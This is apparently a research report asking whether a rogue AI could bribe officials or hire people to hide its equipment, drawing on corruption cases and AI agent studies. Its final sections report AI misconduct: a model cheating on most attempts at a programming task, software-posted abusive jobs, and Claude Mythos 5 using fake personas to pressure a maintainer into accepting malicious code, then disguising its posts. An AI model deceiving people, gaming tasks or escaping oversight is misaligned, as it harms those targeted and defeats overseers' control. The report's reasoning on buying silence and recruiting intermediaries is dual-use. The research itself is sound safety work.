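A bribe can be traced even when the document it bought is genuine. The South African investigation began with a whistleblower and led to searches of five refugee offices, where the unit seized phones and computers and found messages between officials and applicants. Investigators could then match approvals with payments made years earlier. However, the consequences have been slow. The Parliament of South Africa (2026) reports that its home affairs committee was still asking for faster investigations and disciplinary action in March 2026.

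Malawi's immigration service began a crackdown of its own. By November 2026 it had apprehended more than 1,000 foreigners and linked 45 suspects to attempts to get passports by deception, according to allAfrica. The lawyer Benedicto Kondowe warned that insiders might be helping, though this has not been confirmed. Anyone who had bought a document from a corrupt official would have had reason to worry, because that official could not necessarily protect them from a check by someone else.

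Officials may also sell warnings of raids. The Nyasa Times report *Malawi’s immigration system turned into a marketplace* (2026) alleges that a broker in Blantyre sold permits for 2 million kwacha each, and that officers tipped the broker off before raids. Each person who wanted the warning supposedly had to pay another 2 million. The sources are anonymous and the immigration department had not responded, so the story needs confirmation. If it is accurate, each extra payment covered only one raid, and a buyer would have had to pay again for the next.

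### Scam compounds in Myanmar and Cambodia

The longest-lasting protection on record in this area went to scam compounds, and it did not come from underpaid clerks. Scam compounds are guarded sites where workers defraud people online, often by gaining a victim's trust and then proposing a fake cryptocurrency investment. Many of the workers arrived under false pretences and cannot leave. The sites need land, a lot of electricity and a steady supply of people, so local authorities are almost certain to notice them.

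In Myanmar, scam compounds grew up in Myawaddy, a township on the Thai border. The Karen National Army, a militia with a reported strength of more than 10,000, controls much of the area. It has been allied with Myanmar's army since 2009, according to the US-ASEAN Business Council. When the US Treasury sanctioned the militia in May 2025, it accused the group of leasing land to criminal organisations, selling them electricity and guarding their compounds. Survivors of KK Park, one of the best-known compounds, reported that the soldiers there wore the militia's insignia. A militia spokesperson denied that the group was involved in scams or trafficking, according to bne IntelliNews' *US sanctions Karen National Army leader, two sons over cyber scams*.

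If the Treasury is right, the operators bought electricity and protection as well as silence from their landlord, who earned money from them for as long as they stayed. This resembles the repeated payments that make corrupt deals hold, but the seller here also commanded the only armed force nearby, so no local inspector could have undone the deal.

Someone stronger could still do so. The militia depended on its alliance with Myanmar's army, but the army also had reasons to tolerate the militia. After resistance forces took the town of Myawaddy in April 2024, the militia played a major part in returning it to the army's control, according to the US-ASEAN Business Council. The militia's usefulness to the army may have protected the compounds as much as any payment did.

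Foreign pressure built up during 2025. Khaosod English's *US Imposes Sanctions on Myanmar Ethnic Militia for 'Facilitating Cyber Scams'* (2025) reported that in February militia troops inspected hundreds of foreigners at a building in Shwe Kokko, where the militia has its headquarters, and that their leader promised to return illegal workers to Thailand. The United States was evidently not convinced that the scam business was over, because in September it imposed sanctions on three people and six companies connected with the town and the militia.

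In October, Myanmar's army raided KK Park. The next month, the United States sanctioned a second militia in the same state, the Democratic Karen Benevolent Army, and a Thai company, according to Khaosod English's *U.S. Sanctions Thai Company Tied to Myanmar Scam Operations* (2025). The United States also set up a Scam Center Strike Force to combine sanctions, seizures and prosecutions (US Treasury, 2025).

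The raid shows that the protection at KK Park had a limit. It is less clear why the army acted or whether the operators stopped. Foreign sanctions preceded the raid, but the army may have had its own reasons, including a wish to be seen doing something. If two militias in the same state were willing to host compounds, an operator who lost one landlord could look for another nearby. Detecting such a move would require tracking the operators rather than counting raids or freed workers.

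The Cambodian case concerns bribery more directly. In October 2025 American prosecutors charged Chen Zhi, chairman of the Prince Group, a conglomerate with businesses in more than thirty countries. In the indictment, published by the US Department of Justice, they allege that he had chaired the group since about 2015 and secretly enriched it through forced-labour compounds across Cambodia. They also accuse him of authorising bribes to foreign officials, according to SecurityWeek. The Justice Department says executives paid bribes and used political influence in several countries to keep law enforcement away, as Complex reported in *Chairman of Prince Group Indicted for Alleged $15 Billion Crypto 'Pig Butchering'*.

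These are allegations, and Chen was at large when prosecutors unsealed them. If they are true, the group may have enjoyed protection for much of a decade. It ran into trouble with American and British officials, whom it had not bribed. The American government seized more than $14 billion in bitcoin, and both countries imposed sanctions. An organisation that loses its money in a seizure of that size can no longer pay officials to keep quiet.

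The compounds are weaker evidence about an unknown foreign buyer than their size might suggest. Their operators were very different from a remote buyer, because they had people on the ground, paid rent and, in Chen's case, ran a large and visible business. The compounds are also the cases that became notorious. A small site whose owner quietly paid one policeman for ten years would not be on any sanctions list, and neither would one that a policeman betrayed in the first week.

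### Which acts a buyer could count on

A single genuine document is the easiest thing to buy. The official can deliver it in one step, the buyer can check it against the state's records, and it may stay valid for years without another payment. The South African findings are good evidence that people who do not qualify can get such a document, and the weigh stations in Aceh show that officials will reliably overlook a violation when the transaction takes a few minutes. Neither case shows that an official would do the same for something much more serious than an overweight truck or an unlawful visa. An official who suspected that a shipment was dangerous might refuse, or charge far more.

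Delay is probably cheap to buy as well, but the evidence is indirect. Malawian officers could evidently hold up a passport until the applicant paid, so they had the power to leave a file untouched. A buyer who wanted an inspection postponed would be asking for much the same inaction. Inaction is easy to excuse in a short-staffed office and leaves less of a record than a false approval. But a passport applicant has no power to make the officer hurry, whereas a superior or another agency might insist on the inspection. Nobody seems to have measured how often people buy such delays or how long they last.

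Lasting silence exists, but the well-documented examples depend on relationships or force. *On the Governance of Corrupt Exchange*, by Lameke, Malukisa Nkuku and colleagues, found that some minibus and taxi drivers in Kinshasa got to know the officers on their route and paid them a set toll, which let them pick up passengers without the risk of a stop. Drivers without such ties could face long negotiations. These arrangements covered minor matters and were renewed every day with officers who knew the drivers. At the other extreme, a militia or a well-connected patron may be able to protect a large criminal site for years. An ordinary official falls between the two, and there is little evidence that a customs officer or building inspector can keep a serious secret for long when colleagues, successors and superiors can all discover it.

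On this evidence, an AI system that wanted its own equipment in a weak state might be able to buy an import clearance. Keeping the building that housed it unnoticed for years might require a patron who controlled the area. That patron would know where the equipment was and could take it.

Records that investigators already hold could reduce the uncertainty. South Africa's unit could take a random sample of the permits it has linked to bribes, count how many were still valid after one, three and five years, and find out what ended the others. The seized phones may also contain deals in which an applicant paid and got nothing. Comparing the number of these with the number of successful deals would show how often bribed officials deliver, which can't be calculated from successful bribes alone.

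A bribed official's silence is harder to study because there is no case file unless someone exposes the arrangement. Prosecutors could record when each corrupt arrangement began, who exposed it and whether the official had changed posts, but these records would cover only arrangements that failed. Governments would also need to send inspectors from elsewhere to a random selection of sites that officials had certified as clean. If the inspectors found serious violations at sites that local officials had passed year after year, investigators could then try to establish which of those officials had been paid and which had never visited.

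## Whether a deal holds when the buyer never appears

Anonymous buyers have paid people they never met to steal records and to carry out an arson attack, so a buyer doesn't always have to appear in person. But in both cases local people seem to have done much of the recruiting, and the buyers wanted something that could be delivered quickly. Documented cases of a stranger buying a public official's silence for months or years are much harder to find. The people paid in the best-documented cases were employees of private companies or had no special access at all.

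### The Coinbase support agents

Coinbase, the largest American cryptocurrency exchange, hired outside companies to handle customer support. One of them, the Texas firm TaskUs, employed agents in Indore, India. In May 2025 Coinbase disclosed that someone had bribed overseas agents for customer records. The records did not give access to anyone's account, but criminals used them to pose as Coinbase staff and persuade customers to hand over their cryptocurrency. More than 69,000 customers had their data stolen.

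Nobody has publicly established who paid. For *Inside the $400 million Coinbase breach*, Weiss and Roberts (2025) exchanged messages with a person who claimed to be one of the hackers and whom two security researchers found credible. This person attributed the theft to "the Comm", a loose network of teenagers and people in their twenties, and said one team bribed the agents and collected the data, then passed it to others who were better at deceiving customers, with an agreement to split the proceeds. Another source said the callers in recent scams had North American accents. If this is right, the payers were probably a long way from Indore.

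Customers' lawyers have given the most detailed account of the bribes, in a lawsuit against TaskUs. According to *Suspect in Coinbase hack kept data for more than 10,000 customers* (Weiss, 2025), they allege that one agent began selling records in September 2024, at $200 a picture, and took up to 200 pictures on some days. They also allege that this agent and an accomplice recruited colleagues until January 2025, and that team leaders and managers took part. TaskUs rejects the allegations and says it found only two employees who stole data.

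The lawyers estimate that the bribes totaled at least $500,000, according to Digital Money Box's *Coinbase Data Hack Suspect Named, Filing Alleges TaskUs Employees Earned $500K*. At $200 each, that would pay for 2,500 pictures, but the lawyers also allege that a single agent's phone held data on more than 10,000 customers. Either the bribes were much larger than the minimum estimate or the agents did not receive $200 for every customer's record. The second possibility could mean that the payers cheated the agents.

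The bribes were small compared with the damage, whatever their exact total. Coinbase's annual report (2026) lists $311.2 million in cash payments over the incident during 2025, covering customer reimbursements and direct legal costs. Bribes of $500,000 would be about 0.16% of that. Customs officers at Maputo took bribes worth a similarly tiny share of the duty they helped importers evade.

The arrangement seems to have lasted for months, although the dates are disputed. Coinbase traced the breach to late December 2024, while the lawyers dated it three months earlier. TaskUs laid off 226 people in Indore in January. Security researchers quoted by White said that several insiders had provided access over a long period. They also published part of a customer's account record showing dates in February 2025. If that record is genuine, the payers still had a source after the layoffs.

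The public learned of the breach after the payers demanded $20 million from Coinbase to keep quiet. The company refused, disclosed the theft and offered the same sum as a reward for information leading to arrests and convictions. Coinbase told customers that it had already fired the people involved when the demand arrived. The payers had lost control of their insiders by then, but they still had the data and no longer needed inside help.

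The agents were much easier to find than the people who paid them. In December 2025, Coinbase's chief executive announced the arrest of a former support agent in India, according to Bloomberg's *Coinbase Says Former Agent Arrested In India Over Exchange Hack* (2025).

### The arson in east London

On the night of 20 March 2024, two men set fire to a pair of warehouses in Leyton, east London, that companies used to send aid and satellite equipment to Ukraine. The fire injured nobody but caused about £1.3 million of damage. The judge in *Rex v Dylan Earl and others* (Central Criminal Court, 2025) found that the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation by then under the Russian state's direct control, had commissioned the attack.

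Wagner acted through anonymous accounts on the messaging service Telegram. Dylan Earl, a 20-year-old drug dealer in Leicester, had contacted them in 2023. Earl offered the job to Jake Reeves, a contact in south London. Reeves recruited a friend, Nii Kojo Mensah, who brought in two more men, one of whom found a driver through his mother. The people who set the fire were three steps away from Wagner's accounts, and Reeves and the others did not yet know that Wagner was behind the job.

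Mensah told a probation officer that Reeves had offered £20,000, and the judge found no evidence that Mensah ever received it. The broadcaster LBC also reported that the arsonists were promised money they never got. Mensah streamed the fire live to Earl and soon began asking for payment, and Reeves also asked over the following weeks. But Wagner's contacts thought the attack was clumsy and apparently refused to pay the full fee.

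The theory of corrupt deals predicts this failure when one side has to perform first. The payer was also the only judge of whether the work was good enough. Earl was already discussing a second attack, on a London business owned by a Russian dissident, and told another contact that the fee would be cut by at least three-quarters unless the building burned down completely. A worker who disagreed with an anonymous payer about the damage would have had nobody to appeal to.

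More surprisingly, the unpaid fee did not end the relationship. Earl went on taking instructions, and Reeves and Mensah were willing to consider more work. They may have thought staying in touch was their only chance of getting their money, much as unpaid officials in South Sudan kept their posts partly in the hope of being paid again. Or they may have been reckless. All of them were under 25, and the judge rejected the claim that Wagner had groomed Earl, concluding that the main motive was greed.

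Wagner had little control over the people it ended up with. One of the arsonists dropped a knife at the scene, and security cameras recorded the attack. Reeves boasted to a friend about working for Wagner. In response, Earl's handler insisted on approving the place and time of the next fire, but police arrested Earl three weeks after the first, so there was no second fire in London. The three men who went to the warehouse and stood trial received sentences of eight to ten years. The judge pointed out that the operation had not put any Russian national at risk of capture.

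Earl couldn't rely on people either. Ashton Evans, an online contact in Wales, offered to arrange reconnaissance for the second attack and later agreed to carry it out for £25,000. There is no evidence that Evans did any of it. While a suspect, Evans told police that the conversations were an attempt to get a refund on some bad cocaine, but the judge found that Evans had hoped to profit from Earl's activities. Earl could hardly have told from messages which motive was real.

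These men sold labour, so the case is not really one of bribery. Earl came closest to buying an official when an online contact who claimed to be in the British armed forces offered to get whatever information Earl's superiors wanted, provided it was "nothing too crazy". The judge treated this as evidence that Earl was prepared to corrupt a soldier. The remarks don't show that the contact was a soldier or delivered anything.

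### An offer to a BBC reporter

In July 2025 a stranger messaged Joe Tidy, the BBC's cyber correspondent, offering him 15% of any ransom in return for access to the BBC's computers. Tidy describes the exchange in *'You'll never need to work again'*. The stranger claimed to represent Medusa, a criminal group that breaks into organisations and extorts them. Tidy consulted a senior editor and played along. The stranger then raised the offer to 25% and expected a ransom in the tens of millions.

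Tidy asked how an insider could know that the group would pay. The stranger promised a deposit of half a bitcoin, then worth about $55,000. The deposit would have been a hostage in the economists' sense, but it too was only a promise, and Tidy never tested it.

The negotiations lasted about three days. When Tidy stalled, the stranger grew impatient, and Tidy's phone soon filled with requests to approve logins to his BBC account. The BBC cut off his access as a precaution. The stranger apologised and said the deal was still available, but deleted their own account after a few days without a reply. Trying to break in during the negotiations risked losing Tidy's trust, which suggests that the group cared more about getting in quickly than about a lasting relationship.

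The group had also picked the wrong person. It assumed Tidy had high-level access to the BBC's systems, which he did not, and it may not have realised that he reported on cybercrime. A broker inside the BBC would have known both things. A stranger who wants to bribe a customs officer has the same difficulty knowing whom to approach.

Still, the mistake did the group almost no harm. Pinker and colleagues' reasoning implies that a buyer who is no worse off when reported than when refused can keep asking, no matter how many people are honest.

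A buyer with something to lose from being reported is much less likely to find a seller. Suppose one person in fifty would accept an offer, one in ten would report it and the rest would refuse. A buyer who can ignore reports will find a seller after an average of 50 attempts. A buyer whom the first report would ruin has only a one-in-six chance of finding a seller before anyone reports the offer. A criminal group working entirely online resembles the first buyer, while an AI system that had already installed its own equipment in the country would be closer to the second.

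The stranger told Tidy that insiders had helped Medusa attack a British healthcare company and an American emergency services provider. This is weak evidence, because a recruiter has a motive to invent such successes. Tidy also mentions a stronger example from Brazil, where police had just arrested an IT worker for selling login details to hackers. Police linked the sale to losses of $100 million at a bank.

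### Port workers and customs officers

Cocaine traffickers have paid dock workers, and sometimes customs officers, at large European ports such as Antwerp and Rotterdam. These cases are closer to the subject because customs officers are public officials and cocaine is plainly illegal. They also show that officials with a regular salary in a rich country can still be bribed.

Cocaine-smuggling cases are much less useful as evidence about remote buyers. The owner of the cocaine may be on another continent, but the offer usually comes through somebody local, who may already know the worker. Traffickers also use threats. A docker who has helped once and wants to stop may be afraid for their family, so the deal can hold even if neither side trusts the other. A buyer with nobody in the country can't make the same threat believable, and one that hired local criminals to make it would then have local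 partners.

A distant payer can still threaten to expose someone who has taken a bribe. An anonymous payer knows the insider's name, while the insider may know only a username. This makes the offer riskier to accept, but it gives the payer more leverage over the insider once the bribe is taken. A buyer trying to hide a building would have less of this advantage, because a bribed inspector would know its address.

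### How the deals held

The table compares the three cases in which the payer stayed out of sight.

| Case | What the payer got | Local people who recruited others | Whether the insider or worker was paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coinbase | Records of more than 69,000 customers | Support agents, according to customers' lawyers | Yes, reportedly, but perhaps not for everything |
| Leyton fire | Two damaged warehouses | Earl, Reeves and Mensah | Apparently not in full, and the arsonists perhaps not at all |
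| BBC | Nothing | None | No deal took place |

The Coinbase deal probably lasted because the agents were selling pictures of customers' records, which the payers could check straight away and wanted by the thousand. An agent who sent useless pictures would have lost further sales, and payers who stopped paying would have lost their supply. Repeated dealing thus seems to have kept both sides to the deal, even though they had no lawful relationship.

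Few of the things a gatekeeper official sells are both bought repeatedly and easy for a distant buyer to check. A buyer may need only one permit, so neither side has later deals to protect. Buying an inspector's silence does involve repeated payments, but if nothing happens, a buyer abroad can't tell whether the inspector is keeping quiet, has never noticed the site or is waiting while the police prepare a raid. The buyer might not find out that the silence had failed until it was too late.

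The Leyton case is harder to reconcile with a strict version of the theory, in which strangers' promises are worthless. Earl arranged an arson for an anonymous account, and the others carried it out before they were paid. Personal ties explain part of this. Mensah knew Reeves from college and recruited one man who lived nearby, so most of the people at the warehouse were relying on someone they knew. Only Earl dealt directly with Wagner. A chain of local acquaintances can therefore make a stranger's promise look more reliable than it is.

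The name behind the promise may also have made it more credible. Earl believed that the accounts represented Wagner, and Tidy's contact cited an American government warning that Medusa had hacked more than 300 victims. An anonymous person who speaks for a well-known organisation can gain some of the trust that its reputation brings. A rogue AI would have no such reputation unless it worked for an established group or impersonated one.

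On the whole, these cases support a weaker form of the sceptics' argument. Strangers can recruit people for a crime, but they often can't choose good people, make sure the work is done properly or keep it quiet afterwards. These limits may be acceptable to someone paying for arson, but they would be a serious problem for a buyer who wants to remain unnoticed.

### Whether low pay made these people easier to buy

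Support agents at TaskUs earned $500 to $700 a month, according to a source quoted by Weiss and Roberts, and White cites reports of less than $5,000 a year. This is very little by American standards, but it was more than India's economic output per person, and nobody has suggested that the agents went unpaid. Sergio Garcia, who runs a crypto investigations company, told Weiss and Roberts that low wages gave the agents "an economic reason" to accept bribes. That is plausible, but many agents with the same reason apparently took no bribes.

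The bribes were so large that moderately higher pay might not have changed much. An agent who sold ten pictures in a day would have received $2,000, more than three months' salary. Suppose an agent on $600 a month could earn $300 elsewhere. Under the price formula, $200 for a picture is enough if the chance of dismissal for taking it is below about 1.4%. If TaskUs had doubled the salary, that threshold would have fallen to about 0.5%. The raise would have deterred an agent who faced a 1% risk, but not one who thought there was almost no risk.

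Poverty may have mattered more to some of the men in the Leyton case. One was effectively homeless when recruited, and Mensah was off work with an injured leg. Earl, however, had a job with his father and what the judge described as a successful cocaine business. Tidy's contact evidently thought pay mattered, since the contact asked in one message whether the BBC paid Tidy much at all. Tidy refused, but one refusal by a journalist who covers cybercrime is weak evidence of how other employees would respond.

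The Coinbase hack may provide a better test. A person familiar with the incident told Weiss and Roberts that the hackers had targeted several outsourcing companies and succeeded at some of them. If investigators knew how many agents the hackers approached at each company, how many accepted and what each company paid its agents, they could see whether better-paid agents refused more often. They would have to allow for differences in security, since a company that pays well may also watch its staff more closely. TaskUs has alleged that Coinbase's own employees were also involved, which, if true, would weaken the claim that cheap labour was the problem.

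### What the detected cases leave out

Most people who successfully bribe an insider want to keep it secret, so failures are overrepresented among known cases and the success rate calculated from those cases is too low. Suppose investigators learn of 5% of the deals that work and 50% of those that go wrong. If they know of ten of each, there were 200 successes and 20 failures, which is a success rate of 91% rather than the 50% found among the known cases.

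Unreported refusals distort the picture in the other direction. Most people who delete a suspicious message never tell anyone, and few can publish an article about it as Tidy did. If 2,000 people had also refused, only 9% of the approaches in this example would have led to a successful deal. That 9% is the chance that a new approach will work, while the 91% applies only after someone has accepted. Nobody knows the real value of either figure.

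The type of purchase also affects which cases come to light. The warehouse fire was on the news within hours. Coinbase's customers lost money and complained, and White quotes an online investigator who warned in February 2025 that users were losing tens of millions of dollars a month to scammers. When an inspector doesn't visit a building, there is no victim to notice. Detected cases are therefore probably least representative of the purchases that matter most for residual oversight.

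This is a reason for uncertainty, but it doesn't show that many deals have succeeded in secret. If remote payers had often bought officials, some of the deals would probably have collapsed and ended up in court, as happens with ordinary bribery. The lack of well-documented cases could mean that such deals are rare, or that investigators who catch a corrupt official and a local broker have little reason to keep looking for a client abroad.

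### Evidence that would settle the question

The known cases fit both the claim that a stranger with money can bribe an insider directly and the claim that remote bribery works only through local partners, whom the insider already knows or could find again. If local partners are necessary, governments could stop most remote buyers by arresting brokers. Otherwise, the buyers would contact someone else.

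The Coinbase case could provide some of the answer, especially if it becomes clear how the first agent in Indore came to deal with the hackers. If they made contact online and nobody vouched for them, a stranger bought an insider without help. If a former colleague or a local criminal introduced them, the case is much like ordinary bribery with a distant client. The agent's messages would also show whether the hackers paid what they had promised. Some of this may emerge from the lawsuits, which a federal court in New York is handling together. The judge expects TaskUs to be a "major participant", according to Law360's *Estrada v. TaskUs, Inc* (2025).

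It would also help to know what happens to a deal when the local partner is removed. A payer who depends on one broker should lose access when police arrest that broker, while a payer who can recruit directly should soon have new insiders. The customer record from February 2025 may be evidence of direct recruitment, since it dates from after the layoffs in Indore. But the hackers may already have had insiders at other companies, so investigators would need to find out who recruited each one and when.

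Prosecutors could record the same facts in every case of online sabotage or insider bribery: how many people stood between the payer and the person who acted, which of them had met, who was paid, and how long the arrangement lasted. With enough cases, researchers could compare direct approaches with those that went through a friend or broker. Records seized from the payers would be even more useful, because a criminal group's messages may include refusals and undetected successful deals.

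The most direct test would be an experiment based on the integrity tests some governments already run, in which investigators pose as people offering bribes. A government could randomly assign officials to receive the same offer either from an unknown person abroad or through a local go-between, then count how many in each group accepted it and how many reported it. The experiment would need independent supervision and rules on whether officials who accepted could be punished. It would show whether officials would deal with a stranger, but not whether they would still keep the bargain a year later.

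## What AI systems have done with money and hired people

As far as anyone knows, humans paid the Coinbase support agents and commissioned the fire in Leyton. An AI system in their place would have to get and keep money, find somebody willing to help, and manage a corrupt relationship for months. It could have one of these abilities without the others. Software has already posted job offers to people, and an AI model has tried to trick a person into approving harmful code, but neither case involved an AI system bribing a public official.

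### Getting and keeping money

The official in the earlier example wants at least $368 for each month of silence. If a broker keeps half of what the buyer pays, the silence costs the buyer about $8,800 a year. Most businesses could afford that, but a rogue AI would need the money every month and would also have to pay for the computers it runs on.

METR suggested in 2024 that rogue agents might earn enough to support themselves. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026) describes a later trial in which Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model, had $5,000, internet access and four days to make as much money as it could. It made no money in any of four runs, and the $5,000 would have been enough to keep one official silent for less than seven months.

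80,000 Hours also describes a San Francisco shop that a company called Andon Labs put under an AI's control. The AI bought a thousand toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom, then offered them for sale. Its scheduling mistakes closed the shop for three days.

These results are weaker evidence than they look. Many people would also fail to make money from $5,000 in four days, and by October 2026 researchers were already testing Opus 5.5. A rogue AI might also steal money or get it from a human supporter, without any skill at running a shop. But the shop suggests that it is much easier to give an AI a budget than to get it to spend the money sensibly.

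A rogue AI also has to stay running long enough to use its money. METR concluded in early 2026 that agents inside AI companies could not yet make a rogue deployment very hard to shut down. One reason to think agents might start one is that they often break rules when a task is difficult. 80,000 Hours reports that METR found Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts at one hard programming task. Extra computing power would help an agent finish such tasks, so it has a reason to take some.

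METR's assessment relied on the cooperation of the companies, which could withdraw at any point without METR announcing it and could remove non-public information about themselves. METR stands by its conclusions, but it expected agents to improve quickly and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026. Its March finding is therefore closer to a minimum than to an estimate of what agents can do now.

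METR's agents did well when they could make many small attempts, quickly see whether each had worked, and improve. They did much worse when feedback was slow or a failed attempt had serious consequences, and they made errors of judgement that a competent person would probably have avoided. Bribing an official is this harder kind of task, because the buyer may learn nothing for months and an offer to the wrong person can end the whole plan.

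### Job offers on RentAHuman

There is better evidence that AI agents can reach people willing to work for them. Two independent researchers downloaded all 303 job offers publicly visible on RentAHuman on 20 February 2026, about two weeks after it opened, and analysed them in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026). The offers had room for 12,049 workers in total because some asked hundreds of people to do the same thing.

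The researchers labelled each offer independently and agreed closely on which ones raised security concerns, scoring 0.86 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. They sorted the abusive offers into six classes.

| Type of abuse | Offers | Median price per worker | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account fraud | 8 | $13 | Opening email accounts in bulk |
| Impersonation | 4 | $60 an hour | Posing as somebody else in job interviews |
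| Reconnaissance | 12 | $10 | Phoning a library to check its opening hours |
| Social media manipulation | 5 | $1 | Following an account |
| Getting around login checks | 1 | $60 | Helping with one-time codes |
| Referral fraud | 5 | $4 | Joining a cryptocurrency exchange through a referral link |

Mehta and Deshkumar write in their abstract that all six kinds of abuse were available for a median of $25 per worker, but that is the median for nearly all the offers on the site, including harmless ones. It is also a poor guide to what a broker would charge to carry a bribe, because a broker risks prison, unlike a worker paid to follow an Instagram page.

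The number of abusive offers is uncertain too. The classes add up to 35, but a later part of the study counts 51, so the share is between 12% and 17%. Some of the labels are debatable. For example, Mehta and Deshkumar included phoning a library about its opening hours, which is harmless in itself, because software was collecting the answers and could gather information about a more sensitive place in the same way.

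Dubious job offers attracted many applicants. One for opening email accounts drew 87 applications, and the one about login codes drew 79. Another asked workers to find a named person in San Francisco and approach them in person, which is part of what a broker does. However, these applications are weak evidence that people would agree to bribe a customs officer, because applying for a $60 job is free and some applicants may not have understood what they would be doing.

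Very few applications led to paid work. Mehta and Deshkumar count 50,953 applications in their text, but their breakdown by type of posting adds up to 29,953. Even the lower number is about two and a half applications per place. They report that 295 places were filled, or 2.4% of all places, but elsewhere give a rate of 0.8%. Employers had marked 37 offers as completed, but 35 of those showed no worker hired.

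One of the researchers tested RentAHuman by applying for a job following an Instagram page. The researcher followed the page and sent a screenshot as proof, but the employer never accepted the application or paid. RentAHuman holds the employer's money in escrow until the work is done, but this did not help because the researcher did the work before the employer had hired anyone. Wagner's recruits in London had run into the same problem.

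Escrow can make a one-off job safer when the worker can prove it is finished. In early December 2026 RentAHuman told customers to review the proof before releasing the money, and suggested jobs such as inspecting a storefront or collecting a package. An inspector bribed to stay away from a building would have no comparable proof to send. The platform would also have a record of the payment, which a corrupt official or a hidden buyer would want to avoid.

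RentAHuman claimed at the time to have more than 787,000 profiles, which together listed over 100 countries. Some of those profiles may not represent people available for work, and the total does not show how many people live near a particular border post. Mehta and Deshkumar found that only 14 of the 303 offers in February required someone to be at a particular place.

The platform could also make abuse harder by screening offers. Mehta and Deshkumar wrote seven simple screening rules that flagged 52 offers, only one of them wrongly. They wrote the rules after labelling the same offers, so the rules would probably do worse on new ones. The rules would probably also miss an errand that looked innocent on its own, like the jobs in Krook's scenarios where workers do not realise they are part of a crime.

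### Whether the employer was an AI

Ninety-nine of the 303 offers (32.7%) came through what Mehta and Deshkumar call programmatic channels, which let software post an offer without anyone filling in the website's form. Forty-seven of these came through a connection designed for AI agents, and the other 52 came through a more general one for software.

The 32.7% is a minimum for offers posted by software, because software can also operate an ordinary web browser, and Mehta and Deshkumar would have counted those offers as coming from people. The share posted by AI agents acting on their own could be higher than 32.7% for the same reason, or lower, because a person can write a short program that uses either channel or approve each offer before an agent posts it.

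The timing of the offers suggests a good deal of automation. One account posted 20 offers with a median gap of 28 seconds, too fast for someone typing each one. Another group of offers was for phoning an organisation and sending the answers to an address that only a program running on the employer's own machine could use. Neither pattern shows that an AI chose the goal. Some accounts had names such as "Claude" and "Cursor Agent", but users can change these names, and one account posted under three of them.

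Mehta and Deshkumar found direct evidence of people using the site for abuse, but only "suggestive evidence" of agents going beyond what their owners wanted. In one possible case, an account apparently connected to a code editor posted seven software and design jobs, perhaps without the developer's knowledge.

Workers had even less information than the researchers about whether an employer was an AI. The site described the employer as human in 300 of the 303 offers, including all 99 that came through programmatic channels, so a worker who wanted to avoid working for an AI had no reliable way to do so.

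That could help an AI buyer find a broker, but it might make the broker harder to keep. A broker who doesn't know what the client is cannot judge whether it will still exist next month. One who found out later might demand more money, or decide to blame the AI because nobody can arrest it. Mehta and Deshkumar recommend that such platforms label employers accurately, which would let workers know when an offer came from software.

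### A model that pressured a software maintainer

In July 2026 an AI model tried to deceive a person whose approval it needed. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, had given several models a hacking exercise on a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* says that in 10 of the 122 runs, the models took 19 actions against real people and organisations outside the exercise. Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, took 17 of them.

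In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to an open-source project. Anyone can propose a change to such a project, but a maintainer decides whether to accept it. The model researched the maintainers, then used accounts it had created for several invented people to press one maintainer to approve the code. When somebody publicly challenged the code, the model edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. It also told a maintainer, "I don't think your warning is fair", according to *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026). The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

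This is the closest parallel to an AI pressuring an official whose approval is needed, because a maintainer's approval works much like an inspector's signature. But a maintainer is not a public official, and the published accounts describe deception and pressure rather than payment. The maintainer was also being asked to make a mistake, whereas an official who takes a bribe knows that the act is wrong and becomes the buyer's accomplice, so each has to trust the other afterwards.

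The invented people did part of a broker's job by vouching for the newcomer. Their support was worth little because the maintainer could judge the code directly and had no history with them. A corrupt official would have even more reason to ignore invented supporters, since nobody can punish them for cheating.

Nobody had told the models to deceive anyone, but AISI's testing conditions made the behaviour more likely. AISI had given the models internet access and switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking. In some runs, faulty instructions also led the model to conclude that it could not finish the exercise without going beyond its limits. AISI says the faulty instructions do not fully explain the behaviour, because some models acted this way even with correct ones.

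According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five. We cannot infer from the rate under these conditions how often the model would do the same in ordinary use.

During the exercise, Mythos 5 described the people it was targeting as "personas", so it may have thought they were part of the simulation. AISI's researchers tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). They restarted the model from just before it submitted the code and edited its summary of its earlier work, inserting as many as 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then simulated everything that followed so that nobody outside could be harmed.

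With all 16 edits in place, Mythos 5 carried on with the attack every time. When the researchers asked it directly, though, it usually said that an attack would harm a real person and was outside its task. They then added a section to the summary with instructions not to attack, which stopped it in 22 of 25 runs.

Järviniemi and colleagues think the model may have engaged in motivated reasoning, looking for grounds to conclude that its plan was acceptable. For example, it argued that the maintainer must be an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though human programmers routinely use such assistants. Six of the seven models in these replays often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that doing so would harm real people. The exception was Opus 5.5, which may have held back partly because it suspected somebody was testing it.

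These replays are a reason not to rely on a model's statements about bribery. A model might correctly state that paying an inspector is a crime and still pay one if every lawful route to its goal had failed. This is an extrapolation, since the replays were about hacking and the model never had to deal with an accomplice. They are some evidence of what models are inclined to do, but very little evidence of whether models could keep a corrupt official on their side.

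### Persuading an official to accept

Mythos 5 failed to persuade the maintainer, but AI systems have done better in other settings. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that they were more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

Giving to charity is lawful and the donor can forget about it afterwards, whereas an official who takes a bribe has to keep depending on the buyer. Persuasion could still help by making the buyer's promise sound more reliable. In the earlier example, an official who expected such promises to be kept half the time wanted $735. If an AI raised that expectation to 80%, the official would accept $460. The $275 saving would matter little to a buyer with plenty of money.

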